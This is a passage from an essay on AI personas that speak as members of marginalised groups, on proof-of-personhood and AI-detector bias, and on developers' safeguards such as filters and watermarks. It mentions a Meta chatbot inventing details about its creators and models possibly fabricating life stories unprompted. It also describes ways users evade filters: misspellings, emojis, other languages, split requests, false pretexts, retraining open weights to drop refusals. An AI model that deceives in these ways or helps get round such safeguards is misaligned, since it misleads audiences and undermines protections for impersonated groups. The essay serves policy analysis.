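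Researchers run a similar risk when they use language models in place of human participants. Albrecht cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which found that carefully prompted models could reproduce the political attitudes of particular demographic groups, but also a 2024 study by Boelaert and colleagues, which found that models' survey answers varied too little and matched real social groups poorly.

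In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested AI stand-ins for human participants in research on stereotypes. They compared how 193 human annotators and five open-source models responded to 50 identity groups. The models rated marginalised groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and rated white, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

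The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of ratings would have to shift to match another. The average distance between models and people was one and a half to two times a baseline of about 0.32, which reflects how much people's own ratings differ from one trait to another. The researchers also treated a ratio below four-fifths between subgroups as a sign of unequal accuracy, and every model fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

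These models were simulating people who judge groups, not members describing their own lives. The human ratings may reflect prejudice, so a model that matched them perfectly could still be wrong about Black women. The results therefore don't show how accurately a model would speak as a Black woman. They are still a reason for caution, because anyone who asks a model to play a member of a group relies partly on how it represents that group. Another reason is that GPT-4's imitations of identity groups often resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers.

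### Speaking for people who can speak

Humanitarian workers and conflict mediators tried the personas at a workshop in May 2025, and many disliked the idea. Albrecht reports their objections in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025). One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their stories. Others noted that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life".

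The philosopher Linda Alcoff examined a human version of this dispute in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. Nobody had mistaken her for a Native woman, but at a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Indigenous women to be heard. Cameron agreed.

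Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how listeners receive them. When privileged people speak for less privileged people, they often reinforce the inequality between them, even if they mean well. But she rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, since it would let influential people stay silent about other people's oppression. She asks those who want to speak for others to examine their motives, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to and what their words are likely to do.

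Amina's greatest weakness is accountability. Refugees can at least complain to a human advocate who misreports what they want. Amina says "I", but her answers combine the work of survey designers, the agent's choice of documents and the output of OpenAI's model, and nobody responsible for those answers has to answer to the women in Metche.

Albrecht proposes safeguards that address part of this problem. A persona should explain which documents an answer came from and how it reached its conclusion, if asked. Agencies should begin with small pilots, and refugee-led organisations from Darfur should review a persona like Amina, with real power to approve or change it. The paper reports no such review of Amina before she went online. Albrecht also accepts that participation is a right in itself, that proxies should therefore add to it rather than replace it, and that affected communities must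 be able to opt out.

A single refugee probably could not opt out of a composite like Amina, who would sound much the same without that person's survey answers. Approval by a refugee-led organisation is more practical, although that organisation would also be speaking for others. Albrecht has since co-founded Dublr, a company that makes synthetic samples of citizens' voices. At a Carnegie Council event in 2026, he said that citizens should help calibrate these samples and be able to own them. Ownership would address much of Alcoff's worry if it included the power to switch the samples off.

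Amina could sound informed only because people had already asked refugees about their lives. The persona's knowledge came from dozens of documents, and its test relied on four other surveys of real refugees. Albrecht can reply that the alternative to a persona may be no information at all. That argument is strongest where nobody has asked, but a persona has much less to draw on there and is likely to be least reliable.

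### Liv and Emma

Companies also make openly artificial personas, usually to keep people talking. One of Meta's AI-run social media profiles was Liv, presented as a Black, queer mother of two. The Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv about the diversity of its creators. *Off Script* (Taylor, 2026), a comic about AI and digital blackface, reproduces the reply, which described a team of 12 people, ten of them white men.

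The reply is poor evidence about Meta's staff, because chatbots often invent details about how they were made. But it shows what was odd about Liv, since a Black woman who wanted to object to the portrayal could question only the chatbot, whose answers didn't commit Meta to anything. As the backlash grew, Meta said it was removing the accounts because a bug had stopped people from blocking them. It didn't address why it had invented a Black mother.

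Nuance Labs, a Seattle company, released a video persona called Emma on 9 November 2026. Emma looks like a Black woman and reacts with facial expressions while the user is still talking. In two weeks, people held more than a million conversations with Emma and a second persona, Nora. Critics soon described Emma as digital blackface (Hill, 2026, *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*).

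Nuance Labs says in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) that Emma never claims to be human and that the company refuses developers' instructions to make a persona do so. Emma's face and voice come from a real actress, who helped record how she listens and reacts. The company says it wanted a specific character because AI-generated faces tend to show exaggerated, generic emotions.

The actress is Courtney Goffney, who is Black. Skinner's *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* reports that she told Newsweek she was happy with the work but "completely separate from Emma". Copying one willing person is a reasonable way to avoid a stereotyped face, but it doesn't make Emma's words hers, and a user who asks Emma a follow-up question won't get an answer from Goffney.

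Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress consented and was paid, but asks who was involved in Nuance Labs' decision to make the face Black, which the company hasn't said. She adds that a licence signed today doesn't settle what the face may be made to say in two years, or who will own it by then. As such personas spread into adverts and customer service, some people will meet them without realising that they are synthetic.

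A defender could compare Emma to a film role, though the comparison fits her casting better than her dialogue. An actress doesn't need the permission of all Black women to play one, and audiences don't usually ask who wrote her lines. But a film actress knows her lines in advance, while Emma produces new ones in every conversation, and Goffney doesn't see them beforehand.

Goffney did ask for restrictions on Emma's discussion of politics, race and religion, according to *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026). She said that Emma is "clearly Black" but won't discuss it with users. If the restrictions work, they prevent Emma from giving false testimony about being Black. They also give users a Black female persona that will never tell them anything uncomfortable about race, which recalls Tamika Worrell's complaint that Jarren was more palatable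 than real Aboriginal people.

Courquet-Lesaulnier sees Emma as a revival of the "mammy", the stereotype of a Black woman who exists to soothe white people. Emma's design counts somewhat against this reading, since she can disagree with users and pushes back when they are rude. Rebecca Carroll, a critic whom Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes, says: "It's an AI problem. Leave us out of it." Carroll objects to any simulated exchange with a Black woman, so changing Emma's behaviour would not address her objection.

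Who builds a synthetic speaker may matter as well as how it behaves. Onyx Impact's chatbot Aisha also puts Black identity at its centre, but its makers trained it on Black sources, according to *Aisha* (Diallo, 2026). That gives Black writers some influence over what it tells people, though these sources don't give the chatbot experiences of its own.

### AI images of poverty and abuse

Aid charities have a better reason than technology companies to invent people, because showing a real victim can harm that person. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 AI-generated images from campaigns against problems such as hunger and sexual violence. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the danger of such images "poverty porn 2.0". Poverty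 porn is imagery that exploits suffering to win attention or donations.

The children's charity Plan International defended its use of AI-generated girls in a 2023 campaign by saying that it protected the privacy and dignity of real girls. This defence is serious because a girl who has escaped a forced marriage may not want her face on a poster, and a photograph can identify her for the rest of her life.

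But privacy is only a reason to avoid showing a particular girl, and doesn't justify whatever the charity shows instead. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, describes stock pictures of skeletal infants, "Asian children" swimming in waste and white volunteers embracing grateful Africans. The sellers label them as AI, so buyers know they are artificial. Many charities had adopted guidelines against dehumanising photographs of the people they serve, but these pictures bring back the same scenes without needing a photographer or anyone's consent.

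Getting consent is expensive partly because people can refuse. A real mother might agree to a poster that shows her at work but not one that shows her in tears. If the mother is generated, there is no subject to refuse the pose, and the women she is supposed to resemble may never see the poster.

Charities can protect people's privacy and still let them decide what to show. Benest praises a Breast Cancer Now project that used AI to create photographs of women with incurable breast cancer as they imagined themselves in the future, if they had more time. A survivor could similarly tell her own story behind an artificial face she chose. She would be a real speaker, and the charity could ask her before changing her words.

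### Making real accounts seem replaceable

In *On Epistemic Appropriation* (2018), the philosopher Emmalon Davis describes another way to wrong people without deceiving anyone. When ideas developed by a marginalised group become popular with more powerful people, the ideas may become detached from the people who produced them, who then get no credit as knowers. The powerful may also use the ideas in ways that mainly benefit themselves. Davis calls the combination epistemic appropriation.

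Amina fits the first part well. Refugees supplied much of her information through surveys, interviews and online discussions, but listeners hear it from a character the researchers invented. Ordinary surveys also remove respondents' names, often for their safety, but a table of results still reminds readers that people answered the questions. A conversation with Amina can leave someone feeling that they have met one of those people, and Albrecht himself warns of an "illusion of community engagement".

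The second part depends on who benefits. If Amina's answers brought more food to Metche, refugees would share in the benefit. If agencies mainly used her to save the cost of consulting refugees, Davis's description would fit much better. It fits Emma less well in either case, because Goffney contributed her face and mannerisms rather than ideas developed by a community, and the company paid her.

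A persona could also affect the credibility of real refugees. Albrecht suggests that aid workers might use one to double-check survey responses that seem "improbable or inauthentic". In response to the measles question, refugees reported that 96.4% of them were vaccinated. An aid worker who found this surprisingly high could have asked Amina, and the persona's answer, that vaccination was hard to get, would have given him a reason to doubt true testimony.

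No experiment has tested whether people use personas in this way. Some workshop participants would presumably become curious and seek out real refugees instead. But an official who can question Amina in English at any hour may come to see a meeting with a real refugee, which needs an interpreter and a journey, as an unnecessary expense. Miranda Fricker counts failing to ask someone for her testimony as testimonial injustice when prejudice is the reason. A tight budget is a different reason, though it may most affect people whom officials were already inclined to ignore.

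### Where an artificial speaker may help

Training is probably the best use for these personas. Albrecht's team also built Abdalla, a simulated commander in the Rapid Support Forces, so that negotiators could practise before meeting a real one. Mistakes made with Abdalla don't put a food convoy at risk. Workshop participants thought that personas could also help aid workers notice their own biases before they met refugees. In both cases the trainee expects to meet real people afterwards, so the persona doesn't replace them.

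The simulation still has to be good enough to teach the right lesson. In the published transcript, Abdalla at first insists on military escorts for aid convoys, but he soon praises a plan for monitors without soldiers as "pragmatic". When the researchers had him talk to Amina, he agreed with nearly everything she said. Albrecht found the negotiation typical of talks with armed groups, but he judged it from reading it and did not measure it against real talks. Human Rights Watch and others have accused these forces of crimes against humanity, and a negotiator who had practised only on Abdalla might expect too much goodwill. Current models could probably play a less agreeable character if instructed to.

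Stand-ins can also spare research participants harm. A psychologist who wants to know whether questions about rape are clear could try them on a model first and remove the worst ones before any survivor reads them. She would use the model's answers only to test the questions, since they would be poor evidence about survivors.

The hardest case is a place where no witness can safely speak, such as a besieged town with no telephone connection. An agency may have to decide within hours what to load onto a truck. A model that combined earlier surveys with reports from similar towns might help, and refusing to use it out of respect for the residents wouldn't help them. But the agency could present the model's estimate as a forecast, with sources and a margin of error, without giving it a face or having it use the word "I". Once the telephones worked again, the agency could call someone in the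 town and ask what the estimate had got wrong.

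## The burden of proving that one is real

An aid agency that wants to hear from real refugees can send someone to meet them, but a genuine speaker whom strangers doubt online usually has to convince them herself. In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) describes a teenager who spent hours writing an analysis for Reddit and got replies such as "holy ai". The teenager asked, "How can I convince someone my writing is real?" Another was accused of using AI because an essay contained an em dash.

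Zhu used language models to sort 11,083 posts about AI from the forum r/teenagers. The odds that a post was mainly about authenticity rose by 46% a year between January 2023 and July 2026. That category includes worries about fake images as well as false accusations, so the increase doesn't measure how often people doubt genuine writing.

A viewer can type "bot" under a former detainee's video and scroll on with almost no effort, while she has to work out what would convince him.

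### Three separate proofs

A former detainee who says that guards withheld medicine may have to show that she is human, that she was detained and that the account is her own. Proving one of these does not prove the others. A political consultant who posts as an invented refugee is human but may never have been detained. A real former detainee could read out a script that an activist group wrote about events she never saw. Even a speaker who proves all three may be mistaken or lying about the medicine.

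| Method | Is she human? | Was she detained? | Is the account her own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | Yes, when she enrolled | No | No |
| Release papers checked against her face | Usually | Yes | No |
| Vouching by people who know her | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| AI text detector | No | No | Weak evidence |
| Answering questions live | Less reliably than before | Some evidence | Some evidence |

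### Proof of being human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then gives her one. When a website asks for proof, her phone performs a calculation showing that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site identifies her by a pseudonym that works only there, so neither the issuer nor other sites can use the credential to trace what she writes.

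This would make large operations harder. If one operator ran all 304 of the TikTok accounts with AI-generated Trump supporters, and TikTok allowed only one account per credential, the operator would have needed 304 credentials. It would do much less to stop a single convincing fake. Jarren's creator is a person and could get a credential, but it wouldn't show whether he is Aboriginal. Adler and colleagues also accept that someone could verify an account and then hand it to an AI.

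The best-known system in use is World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. World says it has verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports plans to expand its use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but users still had to visit an Orb to prove they were human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*), which is a serious obstacle for someone in a refugee camp or in hiding.

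Handing over biometric data is also risky, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. *BioBind* (2026) explains that World's existing face check runs on the user's phone, but a draft design for re-authentication would give a protected part of a cloud server access to the raw biometrics.

Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer. One registered issuer would check a person's identity and give her a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. Nobody has deployed the full design, and Porcelli acknowledges that a machine could still write a page that a person vouches for. People can also sell their proof. Users of Idena, an earlier system, rented theirs out, and *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials.

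Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects their accounts, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). This spares most users but puts the burden on those who look suspicious. A refugee who opened her account last week and hides her location may look more like a bot than an established member does.

### Documents that expose the speaker

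Identity documents often don't show whether a speaker belongs to a marginalised group. A Syrian passport in the name of Amina Arraf would have shown that she existed, but not that she was a lesbian. Documents that do show membership, such as a rape survivor's police statement or an asylum seeker's account of why she fled, tend to be the most dangerous to share. Many survivors never go to the police, so they have no statement. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues warn that refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential.

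Sami Hamwi, the gay Damascus editor who investigated Amina's supposed arrest, wrote under a pseudonym. If readers had demanded proof of his identity after the hoax, he would have had to risk his safety or lose their trust.

Companies that check documents add a further risk. In February 2026 Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* objected that Peter Thiel is a major investor in Persona, which checks ages for several large platforms. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which has supplied data tools to the American immigration enforcement agency. The investment doesn't show that Persona shares anyone's data with Palantir or the agency, but an undocumented migrant might still reasonably decide not to upload her face.

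Anonymous credentials could reduce the danger. Adler and colleagues say people could combine proof of personhood with proof of another fact, such as where they went to college. A refugee agency could similarly certify that someone is a refugee without revealing her name. But the agency would need a list of the people it had certified, and nobody could safely keep a list of gay people in a country that imprisons them.

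### Vouching and who it leaves out

People who know a speaker can confirm much more than a document can. An Aboriginal man's family and mob, for example, can say whether he is one of them. This works best in small groups. A reader on another continent doesn't know the people vouching for him, and a single impersonator could invent them too.

Vouching also gives a community power over people who don't fit. Australian authorities often ask for community acceptance, along with descent and self-identification, as evidence that someone is Aboriginal. Yet officials took many Aboriginal children from their families during the twentieth century, and some of their descendants have no community that remembers them. A gay refugee may fear his compatriots most, so asking them to vouch for him could expose him to the people he fled.

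An unpopular opinion can also lead others to doubt that a speaker is real. The Zurich researchers invented a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, but some real Black men hold that view too. Members who disagree with one of these men may be tempted to call him a fake.

### Detectors that accuse the wrong people

AI detectors need only the text, so they seem to avoid these problems, but early ones made very unequal errors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) reports how Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18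 essays.

The detectors probably misjudged non-native writers because they treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native. A refugee could therefore have avoided a false accusation of using AI by having ChatGPT revise their writing. Impostors could avoid detection too, since telling ChatGPT to use more literary language cut the detection rate for its own essays from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

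Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for a similar bias in about 60,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words to rule out an effect of length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap was statistically significant but was only four or five posts in a thousand. Posting in a particular forum is a rough guide to whether someone is autistic, and AI may have written a few of the posts.

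Both findings concern older detectors. Chambers and Kelley's test is recent, but the tool they tested dates from 2019, and detectors on sale at the end of 2026 may make far fewer mistakes. Chambers and Kelley cite a later report by Turnitin, which sells a detector, that results for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts under 300 words. This is somewhat reassuring for essays, but many social media posts are shorter than that.

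A detector's false positive rate strongly affects how many of the people it accuses are real. Suppose 1,000 genuine detainees and 250 impostors each post once, and a detector catches every impostor. If it also flags 61% of the genuine detainees, about 71% of the people it accuses are real. If it flags only 1.7%, that share falls to about 6%.

If a Syrian refugee used a model to translate her own account, even a perfect detector could mislead readers, who might see the text correctly identified as AI-generated and wrongly conclude that she didn't exist. Explaining how she used AI might not win their trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. In LeeYouk's own study, 15 viewers examined posts whose creators explained where and why they had used AI. The viewers found the explanations useful, but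 approving of an explanation didn't consistently lead them to trust what the post showed.

### Drawing live to answer an accusation

Some communities now test the person, having given up on judging finished work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese online community where people pay artists to draw anime-style characters. A member who suspects an artist of secretly using AI can challenge her to an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet. Both sides often leave a stake with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. The artist then draws a subject set by the accuser, usually without knowing it in advance. Afterwards, experienced artists and buyers vote on whether she used AI in the disputed picture.

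A stream usually lasts about two hours, but some have run overnight. One artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, and said early mockery from viewers had damaged her concentration. She had refused to show her hands and surroundings on camera because she found the demand degrading. In another case, the rules limited toilet breaks to five minutes. A third artist reported online harassment to the police, who opened a case.

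Many members also took refusal as a sign of guilt. Volunteering evidence could backfire too. When one artist posted a video to prove his innocence, a critic said it looked fake because it began with finished lines and showed no rough draft. Another artist thought completing the drawing would clear her, and learned only after losing that it wouldn't. One participant guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves. Shen and colleagues found few ways for a wrongly accused artist to restore her reputation.

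Some of the people harmed may not have been innocent. Only three of the 17 people interviewed were accused artists, two of them lost, and a live drawing can't establish how someone made an earlier picture. The researchers recruited people because they had taken part in a bet, not because they were marginalised, and all 17 were women because of who belongs to the community. The study therefore shows how a public test can harm people, but not whether it harms marginalised people more. Its most relevant finding is that outsiders seemed more likely to be accused and less able to negotiate the rules.

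An artist can at least demonstrate her skill on a new picture, but a live test for a rape survivor would mean describing the assault again while strangers looked for inconsistencies. Passing would also prove less than it once did, since AI personas such as Emma can already hold a conversation on video.

### Saying less in order to be believed

Some speakers may avoid the test by leaving out whatever might provoke it. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson describes a related practice, "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker limits her testimony to what her audience shows it can understand. In one of Dotson's examples, a Black woman tells a white stranger in a library that she is researching how to raise Black sons. The stranger asks how that differs from raising white sons, and the woman makes an excuse and ends the conversation.

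Dotson sets three conditions:

- The testimony is unsafe or risky to give.
- The audience has shown the speaker that it can't properly understand what she would say.
- That failure comes, or seems to come, from "pernicious ignorance", meaning a predictable gap in the audience's knowledge that harms someone.

Fear of being called AI can easily meet the condition about risk. If viewers decide that a former detainee is fake, they may harass her and dismiss other detainees too. A teenager who stops using em dashes to avoid the same accusation has much less at risk, and changing his punctuation doesn't remove anything from what he says.

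The condition about understanding is harder to meet. A viewer who suspects that AI made the detainee's video may understand every word and doubt only who is speaking. If the detainee drops the story because she expects that doubt, she has silenced herself, but not quite in Dotson's sense. The case is different if commenters say that she must be AI because a real victim would cry or remember events in order. Those comments show her that the people writing them don't understand how people talk about trauma, and she may leave out the parts she can't tell in the expected way.

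On Dotson's account, pernicious ignorance doesn't have to be anyone's fault. Being unable to recognise AI might therefore count, since it is predictable and harms genuine speakers. But this would also apply to a banker whom viewers took for a fake. Ignorance about how refugees or survivors speak fits her examples better, because it results from many audiences having had little need to learn about them.

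Fear of being called AI leads to smothering in some cases, but nobody has measured how many. One likely form is avoiding certain subjects. Language models playing Black Americans wrote a lot about resilience and justice, so a real Black woman might avoid those subjects even when she wants to talk about them. The closest evidence comes from the drawing bets, where one participant noticed artists avoiding ordinary corrections for fear of looking suspicious.

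### Belief for some and exposure for others

Verification would help many genuine speakers but might harm those who fail the check. In the detainee example, when 80% of apparent former detainees are genuine, a hearer's belief after one report is 0.66. If a new check passes nine in ten genuine detainees and one in ten impostors, about 97% of verified speakers are genuine, and belief in their reports rises to 0.77. Only 31% of unverified speakers are genuine, and belief in their reports falls to 0.41.

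Average belief in genuine detainees rises from 0.66 to 0.74, so the check benefits them as a group. But each detainee who can't use it loses more than twice as much credibility as each of the others gains. Adler and colleagues foresee this problem, warning that audiences might discount people who choose not to verify, and that hostile governments might silence critics by denying them credentials.

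The tenth who are left out are unlikely to be a random sample. They may include detainees who are still fighting deportation or whose relatives are still inside. If so, the check would make audiences doubt some of the people with the most recent knowledge of the centre.

Hearers could allow for this by asking whether a speaker has a good reason to hide. If she is plainly in danger, her lack of verification is weak evidence that she is fake. But impostors can also claim to be in danger, as the man who posed as Amina Arraf did.

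A better arrangement is for someone the audience trusts to check the speaker privately. A journalist or lawyer could meet the detainee, read her release papers and question her about what she saw, then publicly confirm, without naming her, that she was held there. This covers all three proofs, and she has to reveal her identity to only one person. A hacker could still steal her file from that person, or a court could order them to hand it over. She also has to find someone willing to do this, and many people leave detention without knowing a journalist or lawyer.

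## What model developers can prevent and what they owe

A former detainee needs someone to vouch for her partly because AI tools have made it so cheap to invent a person like her. Model developers, the companies and groups that train or release those tools, could reduce that burden by making impersonation harder. Four tests help to decide how much responsibility they and others bear:

- People are more responsible the more they contributed to a harm, so a man who writes a fake refugee's post is more to blame than the shop that sold him his laptop.
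- They are more responsible if they knew about the harm or should have known, like a landlord whose tenants have reported a gas leak.
- They are more responsible if they could have prevented it at reasonable cost, like the owner of a swimming pool who never locks the gate.
- They are more responsible if they benefit from it, like a dealer who profits from goods he suspects are stolen.

The impersonator ranks first on most of these tests. He chooses the false identity, knows that it is false and could easily prevent the harm by not posting. However, he may not benefit most, since a company that runs a detention centre could gain more from fake detainees than the hobbyist who made them.

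A developer's contribution depends on how much of the deception came from the model. If a user writes a script and uses a video generator to turn it into a video, the developer has only supplied a tool. It is unclear whether anyone instructed the models in the Zurich experiment to invent life stories. If the models did so unprompted, their developers contributed more.

Developers rarely know about a particular fake when someone makes it, but they can know that a type of fake is common. After the news coverage of the food-benefit videos, for example, OpenAI had good reason to expect more of them. One impersonator's subscription is worth little to a large company, so the hardest question is usually what developers could prevent, and how much doing so would burden everyone else.

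### Rules against impersonation

Usage rules list what customers may not do and give a developer grounds to close the accounts of those who break them. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the rules for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, prohibited "misleading others through impersonation, scams, or fraud". Inventing an Aboriginal presenter arguably breaks this rule. But many people take "impersonation" to mean pretending to be a particular person, and OpenAI's more detailed safeguards mostly concern real people. OpenAI likewise describes the deepfake risk of a later image model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, in terms of imagery of "real people, places or events".

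A clearer rule would forbid customers from publicly presenting a speaker as a member of a group when no member is the source of the speaker's words and the audience hasn't been told. Novelists and survivors could still write whatever they liked. But the rule would apply to publishing, and a developer often learns what someone has published only when somebody complains.

### One request from four people

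Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a first-person account by a woman whom the police didn't believe after she was raped. The user might be a novelist, someone who trains police officers to listen, a survivor struggling to describe what happened to her, or an impersonator. All four could type the same request, and the model seldom has information about where the text will go.

A filter would therefore refuse many people who are not impersonators. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every thousand such requests come from impersonators, and that a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly blocking 5% of everyone else. It would stop four impersonators and about 50 other people. A real filter would be unlikely to do this well when both groups word their requests identically.

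A developer could instead stop its model from writing as a refugee, a rape survivor or a Black woman at all. This would protect the credibility of people in those groups but make it harder for them to speak, because the model would no longer help them with their own speeches, complaints and memoirs, while it could still help a banker with his.

The purpose of a request is sometimes clear from its wording. A request for 50 comments on the same news story from 50 different refugees, each with its own spelling mistakes, is unlikely to be for a novel. An instruction to talk to strangers and never admit to being an AI is another warning sign. A model can refuse these requests and still write in the first person for other users. A model working as an agent has more information about how its text will be used, because it may open the forum account and post the comment itself.

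Users can get around safeguards by hiding what they are doing. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* found that Sora users shared ways to evade the prompt filters with misspellings, emojis and other languages. An impersonator who wants 50 comments could also request them one at a time and claim to be writing a novel.

### Watermarks and provenance data

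Developers can also mark what their models produce. A visible watermark is a logo or label on a picture. An invisible one is a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that software can detect. Provenance data is attached to a file and records how the file was made and changed. The industry standard C2PA adds a digital signature to this record so that software can detect tampering.

All of these marks can fail. People can crop out a logo, and a screen recording produces a new file without the original's provenance data. Invisible watermarks are often more durable, but heavy editing can damage them, and paraphrasing a text can destroy a watermark in its wording. A video without a mark may therefore still be synthetic.

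A mark doesn't show that the speaker is an impostor either, because it records how someone made the file and not whose experience it describes.

A developer may be able to recognise its own videos even after someone has removed the identifying marks. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that its internal search tools could trace images and sound back to Sora "with high accuracy". A newsroom with access to such tools could check a suspicious clip before publishing it, but each developer's tools would recognise only that developer's output.

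### Monitoring accounts and choosing defaults

An account's history can reveal a pattern that no single prompt does. The models in the Zurich experiment, for example, must have drafted about 17,000 replies. The companies that supplied the models might have noticed a customer preparing to argue with so many strangers.

Monitoring is less effective against someone who makes one convincing video. It could also deter the people it is meant to protect. An undocumented migrant who uses a chatbot to draft an asylum claim has good reason not to want a company's staff to read it.

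Developers can change a model's default behaviour without guessing each user's purpose. A model asked for a persuasive comment about policing could leave out personal experience unless the user supplied some or asked for an invented narrator. Novelists and trainers would lose almost nothing, because they could still ask for such a narrator. If the Zurich models made up life stories without being asked to, this default might have prevented many of those stories.

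Developers can also test whom a video model depicts when the user doesn't specify. If users asked for a food-benefit recipient and the model almost always showed a Black woman, it would be adding a stereotype they hadn't requested. Developers are most responsible for characters they create themselves, such as Meta's Liv, because they choose the character's identity as well as supplying the technology.

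### Sora's safeguards

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Its filters checked each prompt, then the finished video's frames and transcript. In OpenAI's own tests, the filters caught 96.8% of videos that broke its rules on extremism and hate, and let through 99.1% of acceptable ones. The published results covered six categories, including nudity, violence and political persuasion, but none measured whether Sora would help someone pose as a member of a group.

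The safeguards against misuse of people's likenesses were fairly strict. Users couldn't make videos of real people unless those people had consented through a feature called cameos. An invented woman had no likeness to protect, so these safeguards didn't apply to her. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and hard for software to detect, and said its provenance measures would help reduce the risk.

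Complaints soon led to changes. Users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston despite the consent rule, and after he alerted his union, OpenAI agreed to work with the union and talent agencies on stronger protections, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes other users' videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. His daughter Bernice King called the use of his image "demeaning" (Fortune, 2025), and his estate complained. OpenAI then paused videos of him and said authorised representatives and estates could ask it to stop the use of a likeness, CP24 (2025) reported.

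*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, criticises OpenAI for allowing videos of dead celebrities in the first place. King's estate could at least object. The food-benefit videos that spread that autumn also showed Black people stealing groceries, but the women in them were invented and had no relatives or agents to complain.

When it launched Sora, OpenAI said that all videos would carry a visible watermark and C2PA data. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes a test of videos from Sora's website that found no C2PA data in those with a visible watermark. Only videos downloaded without the watermark, an option for subscribers paying $200 a month, contained the data. This was one person's test, and the same source adds that free websites can erase C2PA data anyway.

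By March 2026 the promise itself was weaker. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said only that "many outputs" had visible watermarks. The company had also begun to let users who declared that they had consent from the people pictured animate photographs of real people, although it said it would always watermark these videos when users shared them.

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). It closed because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), and not in response to impersonation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI has since planned to bring it back. People can still repost old Sora clips or use a competitor's video generator.

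### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model without the developer's involvement, which weakens every measure:

| Measure | On the developer's own service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The developer can close an account | A licence may forbid impersonation, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
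| Refusals | Users have to find a way round them | Users can retrain the model to stop refusing |
| Watermarks and provenance data | Users may remove them afterwards | Users may be able to switch them off beforehand |
| Account monitoring | Staff can spot bulk impersonation | The developer has no account to monitor |
| Defaults | Users can override them with an instruction | Users can also change them permanently |

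The developer decides what to include in the training data and whether to release the weights. It can leave out instructions for building weapons, which would inconvenience few people. But a model trained without any testimony from refugees would know less about refugees and rely even more on what outsiders write about them.

Open weights also benefit genuine speakers. A refugee organisation could run a model on its own computer to help people draft asylum claims without sending their stories to a company.

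Even a safeguard that takes only an afternoon to get round might stop some impersonators. A developer that keeps its weights private might argue that its safeguards are pointless if impersonators can download another model. This is a reasonable point about skilled and determined groups, but many impersonators seem to take much less trouble. Some people posted food-benefit clips with Sora's watermark still visible, although they could have tried to crop it out.

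### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

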